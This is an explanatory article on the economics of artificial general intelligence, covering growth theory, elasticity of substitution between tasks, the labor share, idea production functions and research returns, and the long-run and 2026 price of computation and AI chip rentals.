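# Economic effects of AGI on technological progress, growth and the price of computation

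## Basic concepts of growth, automation and computation

In economic terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. The economics of AGI is the study of how production, research, wages and the price of computation would change once machines could substitute for people throughout the economy. The supply of workers and researchers has so far depended on the size of the population, which changes slowly, but with AGI it would depend on how many computers and robots people build.

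Estimates of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen of them. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points. The highest, from a simulation called GATE by the research institute Epoch AI, is 30 points. Eleven of the fourteen lie between 0.1 and 3. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work machines will take over. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, while in GATE it eventually does all of them. The rest comes from different views of how an economy responds to automation, and understanding that dispute requires some basic growth theory.

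### Output and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the total for the whole world. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving describes gross world product in two equivalent ways: as the number of people times their average income, or as all the goods and services they produce, each weighted by its value. Total output can therefore double when the population doubles, even if average income stays the same. Output per person, adjusted for inflation, is the relevant measure for living standards.

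The economists Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP statistics also miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalized services, according to a summary of their work by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. A large benefit from AI could therefore add little to measured growth.

Growth compounds, so modest-looking differences in the yearly rate lead to very different incomes over time. An economy that doubles its income in 15 years grows at 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year. Growing tenfold in that time requires 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 percent a year.

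| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The first row describes the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, making Americans roughly twenty times as rich as they were at the start. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived in that time without the growth rate rising. He also suggests that growth might have slowed without these inventions, and that AI may be the next one to keep it at 2 percent. The historical record alone can't show whether growth would have slowed, because we can't observe the United States without these inventions.

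Growth has not been steady over longer periods of history. The Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year, according to Trammell and Korinek's survey of the theory, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020). Since growth has sped up at least once, 150 years of steady growth in one country are weak evidence that it cannot speed up again.

People who say that AI will "raise growth" may mean any of three things. The first is a higher *level* of output. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, a technology might make every business 10 percent more productive, once, over the course of a decade. Growth would run at about 3 percent for those ten years and then return to 2, leaving the economy 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. The second is a permanently higher growth *rate*. If a technology raises growth from 2 to 3 percent for good,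 the economy is also 10 percent larger after ten years, but it is 63 percent larger after fifty. GDP figures would look almost the same in both cases during the first decade.

In the third case the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose output takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. These periods add up to 20 years, so the equations give infinite output at that date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth and the date a singularity. The growth rate can also rise forever without output reaching infinity at any date. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out infinite output. The equations could still describe a real economy for a while, until it runs short of land, energy or something else. A looser term, explosive growth, usually means growth of about 30 percent a year or more, whether or not the rate keeps rising.

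### Why capital alone is not enough

Growth theory starts from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which measures how much an economy produces with given amounts of capital and labor. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both K and L doubles output. A second set of factories with a second set of workers should make as much as the first.

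Doubling K alone does less. A common choice for F is K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), where the one-third matches the share of income that capital has historically earned. With a fixed workforce, twice the capital then gives 26 percent more output. It takes eight times the capital to double output and a thousand times to raise it tenfold. Each further machine adds less because there are fewer workers to run it, while the cost of maintaining and replacing machines grows with their number. Trammell and Korinek think the evidence shows that people and machines substitute for each other less easily than this formula assumes. If so, a fixed workforce can produce only a limited amount of output, however many machines are added.

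Sustained growth in output per worker has to come from better technology. Economists measure growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth. If output and capital each grow by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent, with weights of one-third on capital and two-thirds on labor, then capital contributes 1 point and labor about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points of TFP growth. This remainder also includes any errors in measuring the inputs.

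AGI is important in this framework because labor (L) would no longer be fixed. If capital can do the work of labor, adding machines also increases the effective supply of labor, which removes the reason for diminishing returns to capital.

### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

The formula above treats labor as a single input. Most current research on automation instead divides production into tasks, which are particular kinds of work within a job. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewing contracts and taking a medical history as examples. Either a person or a machine can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automating a task means switching it from a person to a machine.

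Within a task, machines replace people completely. Replacing one task with another is harder, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily buyers can do it. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero because people buy one left shoe for each right shoe, however cheap left shoes become.

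Take a firm with two equally important tasks, designing products and building them. Let y₁ and y₂ be the amounts of each that it gets done. The standard formula is

Y = [½ · y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

which for σ = 0.5 simplifies to Y = 2·y₁·y₂ / (y₁ + y₂). The firm starts with one unit of each task and an output of 1. Then AI multiplies the amount of design, and the amount of building stays where it was.

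| σ | Output with 10 times the design | With 100 times | With unlimited design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in half of the firm's work nearly doubles its output, but further improvement adds almost nothing because building is now the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such a task a "weak link" and show more generally that whenever σ is below 1, output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of every task but one. The firm can raise the ceiling, but not remove it, by moving designers over to building. If that doubles the amount of building, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4 times the original output.

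The value of σ also determines design's share of the firm's costs. After the hundredfold improvement, that share falls from half to about 1 percent if σ = 0.5, but rises to 91 percent if σ = 2. Trammell and Korinek give a historical example of each case. As food became plentiful, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, because other goods are poor substitutes for food. As factory goods became plentiful, they took up a larger share of spending, because they are very good substitutes for handmade goods.

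Much of the disagreement about AI stems from disagreement about the value of σ, which measurements have not settled. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### The labor share

The labor share is the part of output that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series, the labor share is labor compensation divided by output, both in current dollars. The average wage is the labor share times output per worker, so it does not have to fall when the labor share falls, provided that output per worker grows fast enough. For example, if output per worker triples while the labor share falls from 60 to 20 percent, the average wage does not change.

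Economists long treated the labor share as roughly constant. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor listed this as a regularity, along with steady growth per person. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of their survey, examines the conditions under which AI would break both regularities. In the United States, the constancy of the labor share already looks doubtful. The share was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. GDN Online reported that it was 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline started decades before current AI.

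### Where better technology comes from

If growth depends on A, we next need to explain what makes A grow. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2024) uses computers to show how ideas differ from ordinary goods. A thousand workers need a thousand computers to become more productive, but a single new idea can help any number of people at once. Even a small group of researchers can therefore raise everyone's income.

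Ideas also get harder to find. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones introduced in 1995, a production function for ideas captures both facts:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ / A^β

S is research input, in the past mostly the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. A larger β means that each advance in technology slows the next one more.

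With illustrative values of λ = 1 and β = 2, the number of researchers has to grow by 4 percent a year for A to grow steadily at 2 percent, because new ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls toward zero. If their number doubles once and then resumes its old growth rate, technology ends up about 41 percent more advanced than it would have been, and its growth returns to the old rate. A one-time increase in research therefore raises the long-run level of technology, but sustained growth requires research to keep growing. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, concludes that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the worldwide number of people looking for ideas.

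With β = 0, a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth, and with β below zero, growth would be hyperbolic. In published estimates, β is well above zero. But these results all assume that S does not depend on A. If machines can do research, and research makes machines better and cheaper, then S rises with A, and growth can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find.

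### AGI and computing power

Trammell and Korinek reserve the term AGI for systems that perform all *cognitive* tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which leaves out physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The broader economic definition also includes physical work, done by AI together with robots.

Whether a job is automated also depends on what the machine costs. A robot that could replace any worker, but at ten times the wage, would change very little until its cost came down. If an AI system can do a job "given enough compute", its economic effect therefore depends heavily on the price of that compute. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, wages converge on the cost of the computation that could replace a person.

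Compute is computing power, measured in operations per second or in total operations. How much useful work it does depends on three quantities that are often confused. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of equipment buys. Software efficiency is how few operations a program needs for a given result. The total stock of compute is how much hardware exists, and it can grow through spending even if chips never improve. Economists multiply the stock by software efficiency to get effective compute. Suppose a company spends ten times as much on chips, each dollar buys twice the speed, and its software needs a quarter of the operations. Its compute has grown 20-fold and its effective compute 80-fold.

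Software can improve quickly. GATE, in Cunningham's summary, assumes that the compute needed to train a given AI system halves every 9 to 16 months. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis find that the price of "intelligence" bought from language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to an abstract reprinted by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*. Most of that fall must have come from software, smaller models and competition among sellers, because chips did not become a thousand times cheaper in the few years this market has existed.

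### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Historical records show how prices and research effort changed while people did the research, so they are good evidence of trends but much weaker evidence of what happens when machines take over that research. Theory can show what follows from an assumption, such as a σ below 1, but not whether the assumption is true. Simulations add numbers to theory, and Korinek and colleagues say their own scenarios "are not predictions". An experiment can isolate the effect of a particular AI system on particular people doing a particular task, usually over a short period. National statistics cover the whole economy, but they are published late and don't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened that year. Forecasts record what informed people expect, and their accuracy can be tested only after the forecast date has passed.

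## What computation has cost and what it costs now

The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of the price of computation. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices, from clerks who calculated by hand in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006.

### The price of computing since 1850

Nordhaus measured computing power relative to one person with pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated adding machines by how fast they add. He used a formula combining speed, memory and the length of the numbers handled for computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, and benchmarks (standard sets of test programs) for later machines. He then linked these measures into a single series. He calculated costs by spreading each machine's purchase price over its life,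 assuming 10 percent interest, a 10 percent yearly loss of value and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding operating costs.

A million computations by hand took 278 hours and cost roughly $500 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer could do them for about $0.00000000006, so the cost had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion. Wages rose over the same period, so relative to wages the cost fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

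Almost all of the fall in the cost of computation came after 1945. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although neighboring years fit nearly as well. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Engineers then moved to relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs, all within a few years.

| Period | Yearly fall in the real price of computing | Years for the price to halve |
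|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 |

The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages. The rapid fall began two decades before Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the number of transistors on a chip, so it does not depend on one technology. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the middle of the period.

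The early data are poor. Only 12 of the technologies from before 1940 have price and speed figures that Nordhaus considers fairly reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size hardly matters beside a factor of seven trillion. The chain of measures may also have drifted over the decades, which would be a more serious problem. To check this, Nordhaus's colleague Ray Fair had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index.

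### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. The price per operation therefore fell by about a third a year, halving every 1.7 years. This is close to the average pace since 1945 and much slower than the pace between 1985 and 2006, though the historical figures come from a study that measures performance differently.

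Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold each quarter, across 24 kinds of chip, by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation in the data. An earlier Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning. The newer estimate of the doubling time has an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the earlier figure, so it doesn't establish that progress has sped up.

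These prices include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI values the Google chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of Nvidia's chip includes Nvidia's profit. Stronger competition could therefore make computation cheaper even if the chips didn't improve.

### Four different prices

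The price per operation is what a buyer of hardware pays for a given amount of arithmetic. The price per chip-hour is the rent for one chip for one hour, whatever the customer does with it. Users of language models usually pay per token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. What matters to an employer is the price per completed task. Leaving out sellers' margins and the cost of checking the work, the last three are linked:

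price per token = cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens processed in that hour

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The rents in the following example are real one-year contract prices for Nvidia's H100, the chip that accounted for most AI hardware spending in 2023 and 2024. They come from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism.

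| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| Tokens per hour (assumed) | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Price per million tokens | $1.70 | $1.57 |
| Tokens per attempt (assumed) | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Success rate (assumed) | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.68 | $1.25 |

The rent rises by 38 percent, but better software lets the chip process more tokens, so the price per token falls by 8 percent. The cost per task still rises by 84 percent because the system works longer on each attempt. If hardware followed Epoch AI's trend, the purchase price of an operation would fall by about 15 percent over the same five months.

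*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles current and historical prices for running AI benchmarks. The price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about five- to tenfold a year. However, much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run, so a customer who always buys the best model may pay more over time.

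Hardware explains only a small part of the fall in the price of using a model of fixed quality. That price falls by a factor of five to ten a year, and dividing this by Epoch AI's yearly factor of 1.49 for hardware leaves 3.4 to 6.7 for better software, smaller models and thinner margins together. The GATE simulation assumes a smaller yearly factor of 1.7 to 2.5 for training, though the price of using a model and the computation needed to train it aren't directly comparable.

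Spending on tokens can rise even as their price falls. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2026 that its staff had used billions of tokens in a week, at about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion.

### What a chip-hour costs the owner

Suppose a company buys a chip for a price P. The money could have earned interest elsewhere, which costs the company r × P a year. The chip also loses a fraction δ of its value each year, which costs δ × P. Dividing the sum by the hours of use and adding electricity gives

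cost per hour = P × (r + δ) ÷ hours used + power

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price guide from a company that rents out chips, lists an H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000. At $30,000, plus an assumed $15,000 for the chip's share of the server, network and building, P is $45,000. The calculation also assumes an interest rate of 10 percent and that the chip runs for 7,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 14 cents an hour.

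The rate at which chips lose value is the hardest input to estimate. Epoch AI's price for a new H100 fell by 7 percent between 2024 and 2025. Companies that write chips off evenly over six years assume they lose 17 percent of their original price each year. If old chips had to match the falling price per operation of new ones, they would lose about 33 percent of their value a year.

| Yearly loss of value | Cost per hour at 7,000 hours a year | At 2,000 hours a year |
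|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.23 | $3.97 |
| 17% | $1.88 | $6.22 |
| 33% | $2.90 | $9.82 |

Electricity is a minor cost here. Doubling its price would add 14 cents an hour, while raising the interest rate from 10 to 15 percent would add 32 cents. How many hours the chip is used matters much more. Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours a year, which is reasonable for an office computer but would more than triple the cost here.

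The October 2025 rent of $1.70 covers these costs only if the chip loses no more than 14 percent of its value a year. The March 2026 rent of $2.35 covers them if the chip loses up to 24 percent a year. Staff, repairs and taxes would lower both percentages.

Market rents also depend on exactly what the customer rents. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, well above the transaction index of $2.74. Amazon's cloud business charged $6.88 on demand in one US region, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*. SemiAnalysis considers advertised rates a poor guide because most business is done under private contracts, and providers often change their public prices only after the contract market has moved.

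### Rents during 2026

*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 fell from $8 to about $3 before 2026. Most people in the market expected rents to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, demand for AI agents and for generated images and video used up the spare capacity. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s or Blackwell B200s for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

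Short-term prices moved even faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the hourly price of a B200 on the Ornn index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). By late November, H100 rents were nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). The newspaper mentions tight credit as a possible reason. Companies that cannot borrow to buy new machines may be renting old ones.

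Prices then began to fall in part of the market. The financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) relayed a report in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) that multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. On Ornn, the B200's on-demand price fell by only 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24.

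The report attributes the fall in rents mainly to new US export controls, which left more chips for American customers, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers, which reduced AI companies' demand. Some customers also seem to have rented more than they needed. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly looking for others to rent their servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*), and Parekh (2026) wrote that Anthropic was returning chips (*AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). SemiAnalysis, which helps arrange rentals and so has a stake in this market, had concluded in April that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. That forecast held for months, but because rents can drop by a third in weeks, they are a weak basis for estimating the long-run cost of computation.

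### What limits supply

Chip factories are one limit on the supply of computation. SemiAnalysis reported a shortage of capacity on N3, an advanced manufacturing process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Memory is also scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach about five times their year-earlier level for DDR5 and about four times for LPDDR5. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some data-center operators then delayed or abandoned projects, which kept chips off the rental market and pushed rents up further.

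Data centers also need a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis counts a 50-megawatt cluster as about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment. A million such chips would need about 2.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The firm reported rising prices for gas turbines and data center space. Power is a small part of the cost of a chip-hour, but a chip can't run without a power connection, so a shortage of electricity can limit the supply of computation even where electricity is cheap.

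The supply of computation has grown very quickly. New global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the chip company Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open models. The number of workers that a given stock of chips could replace therefore depends heavily on which models run on it.

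### The problem of quality adjustment

Measuring how much cheaper computing has become requires deciding what counts as the same amount of computing. Nordhaus found this difficult even for ordinary personal computers. He compared two benchmark suites on the same 30 machines over 11 months. Performance per dollar improved at 38 percent a year on one suite and 24 percent on the other, and the publishers could not explain the gap. Neither suite weights its tasks by economic importance.

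Over longer periods, computers are used for different tasks. A price index based only on addition would look much like Nordhaus's, but one based on what computers did in 2006 would have fallen faster, because nobody could buy image recognition at any price in 1900. Nordhaus therefore thinks his series, if anything, understates the fall in price.

Official statistics show a much smaller decline. In his comparison, the real US government price index for personal computers fell by 29 percent a year from 1990 to 2004, about half the 58 percent he found for computing power from 1990 to 2002. Government statisticians adjusted for components such as memory and disk size rather than for measured performance. The price of a computer also covers more than computation. A Dell that cost $809 in late 2005 contained a $218 processor, and the price of the rest fell more slowly.

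AI further complicates measuring the price of computation. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on chips' specification sheets, but real programs may run slower because of memory or networking limits. The same H100 can process more tokens in 2026 than in 2023 because software has improved, so the price per token falls even if the chip's rent stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues partly solve this problem for language models by comparing prices at a fixed benchmark score. But developers can tune a model to a well-known test, and it may then match an older model's score while being less useful at work.

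### Why computing remained a small share of GDP

Quality adjustment changes how economists divide spending on computing into price and quantity, but not the total, so computing's share of spending is easier to measure than the amount of computing. In a chart by Jones, information technology stays between about 3 and 4.5 percent of US value added from 1985 onward. By contrast, Jones estimates that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026).

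Computing's share of GDP is its price times its quantity, divided by GDP. Suppose the price falls by 30 percent in a year and people buy 50 percent more. Spending then rises by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), and if GDP in current dollars also grows by 5 percent, the share stays the same. If people buy only 40 percent more, spending falls by 2 percent and the share shrinks, even though the economy uses more computing.

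Jones explains the small share by weak links, the case of σ below 1. Computers became abundant, but the people, buildings and other inputs they work alongside did not. New uses for computers pushed the share up. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000. Computing power per hour worked rose about a trillionfold between the mid-twentieth century and 2005.

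Computing's small share of capital also helps explain why such a large fall in its price did so little for overall growth. Nordhaus argues that the benefit from improving one kind of capital is roughly proportional to its share of all capital. The same rate of progress in computing was therefore worth about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945.

Spending on AI chips has followed a different pattern so far. In Epoch AI's data, worldwide purchases rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of that period as at the start, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. Lower prices cannot explain all of this growth, because AI models also became more useful, which gave companies new reasons to buy chips. If computers came to replace workers rather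 than assist them, demand for chips would also depend on wages, and the historical share would be a poor guide.

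## Measured returns to research effort

Chips improved at a steady pace for decades, but chipmakers had to put more and more people to work on them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measure this decline with a simple ratio:

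research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers, so that higher pay doesn't look like more research. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, research productivity would be constant, and a laboratory of fixed size would produce the same percentage improvement every year. The growth rate of chip density held roughly constant while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year.

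Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in nearly every area they studied. Research effort on corn seed rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at about the same rate. In drug development, research productivity fell roughly fivefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, a nearly thirtyfold increase. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by only 1.41 percent a year over the same period, and its growth was no faster at the end.

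These cases are not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues could include a field only if they could match its progress to the research behind it. They left out the price of light, for example, because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all lowered it, and they did not know how to add up all the research involved. Returns can also fall in every established field without falling overall, if researchers keep moving to new ones. The economy-wide figures partly resolve this second problem, but they are the hardest to interpret.

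### From research productivity to β

In the production function for ideas (growth rate of A = θ · S^λ / A^β), setting λ to 1 and dividing both sides by S gives research productivity = θ / A^β. Each doubling of technology therefore divides research productivity by 2^β. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the 42 years to 2014, and research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Solving 2^(21β) = 18 gives a β of 0.2, the value economists usually quote for chips. The published value for the whole economy is 3.1, so doubling TFP divides research productivity by about 8.6.

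Chips have a lower β than the economy as a whole, even though their research productivity fell faster, because β measures the decline per unit of progress and chips progressed much more. β also depends on how technology is measured. If chips were measured by transistors per millimeter instead of per square millimeter, they would have improved half as fast in percentage terms, and their β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. The β values of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy therefore don't mean that chip design is fifteen times easier than other research, and each is useful only together with the measure of technology used to calculate it.

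### How firm is the figure for the whole economy?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a statistical model with random shocks to the same US data. Their best estimates were 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The errors are large because the number of researchers and TFP both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. For separating β from λ, the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, can be estimated more precisely. They put it at about 0.25, which corresponds to a β of 4 if λ is 1. Dividing the growth rate of researchers by that of TFP gives 3.7.

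A more basic problem is that the data are only weak evidence that research affects TFP at all. Erdil and colleagues tested whether λ could be zero, meaning that extra researchers make no difference, and could not reject it (p = 0.13). There are good reasons outside these data to think that research matters, since somebody has to invent new technology, but a reader who accepts the estimate of 3.1 is relying on those reasons as much as on the data.

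The inputs are rough too. The count of researchers relies on the average wage of men with at least four years of college, and graduates in 1949 were not much like those in 2015. Estimates of TFP also depend on how researchers measure education, capital and real output. For China between 1978 and 2004, one set of output data gives TFP growth of 3.6 percent a year and another gives roughly zero.

### AI software

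For AI, the most relevant measure of technology is software efficiency, and the best data on it come from Stockfish, a free chess engine. Developers have updated Stockfish frequently since 2013, and its testing platform records how many trials they run each day. Erdil and colleagues used the number of trials as research input and converted gains in playing strength into savings in computation, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency.

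Dividing efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by testing growth of 23 percent gives returns of 2.4, while the full statistical model gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Division works only when both series have grown steadily for long enough to settle into a fixed relationship, and according to the fitted model they had not. At the model's estimate, testing growth of 23 percent a year would sustain only about 19 percent yearly growth in efficiency in the long run.

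Here the data show that research input matters (p = 0.004), but developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would distort the estimate. Trials per day count experiments run on computers, and may not be a good proxy for human thinking.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field, and combined the two figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions. The table shows their results converted to values of β, again with λ set to 1. The range for chess is calculated from its standard error.

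| Software | β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 1.2 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Linear programming (optimization) | 0.9 | 0.3–4.1 |
| Computer vision | 0.7 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.3–2.2 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 0.3 | 0.1–0.8 |

Later estimates mostly fall in the same region. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's finding of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. This corresponds to a β of about 0.5 to 0.8, lower than the chess figure. The simulation *GATE* (2025) uses returns of 1.25, or a β of 0.8, and allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This is equivalent to a β of 0.9, with an interval from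 0.4 to 2.2.

"About 1" is therefore a fair but loose summary for AI software. The imprecision matters because, in the simplest models of fully automated software research, progress speeds up by itself if the value is below 1. Published figures for the speed of efficiency progress, the numerator of the calculation, differ by a factor of ten, so better statistics alone won't settle whether the value for AI is above or below 1.

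The low estimates of β may also be too low, because AI researchers had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments during the years these data cover. If the extra experiments produced some of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Help from other fields biases the estimates in the same way. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this help explicitly in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others.

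### How much research must grow

With λ = 1, for technology to improve by the same factor every year, research input must grow annually by that factor raised to the power β. If technology improves by 2 percent a year and β is 3.1, research input must grow by 6.3 percent a year (1.02^3.1 = 1.063).

| | β | Yearly research growth needed for 2% progress | For a doubling every two years | Total progress before the growth rate halves, if research stays constant |
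|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 6.3% | 193% | 25% |
| AI software | 1 | 2% | 41% | 2-fold |
| Chips | 0.2 | 0.4% | 7% | 32-fold |

The last column shows how much technology could improve before its growth rate halved if the number of researchers stopped growing. Technology in the whole economy could improve by a quarter, while chip density could increase 32-fold. Keeping up with Moore's law required 7 percent more chip researchers each year, which compounds over 42 years to the 18-fold increase that Bloom and colleagues measured.

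Rich countries have met the requirement so far by employing a growing share of their people in research, educating more of them, and drawing on a growing population. None of these trends can continue forever. If β is near 3 and nothing replaces the researchers these trends would have supplied, growth should eventually slow.

### Population and ideas over the long run

Before modern times, the supply of inventors depended on technology. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed that better technology produced more food, which led to more people instead of richer people, and that more people had more ideas. In the simplest version, the population grows hyperbolically, meaning that its growth rate is proportional to its size, so a population twice as large has twice the growth rate.

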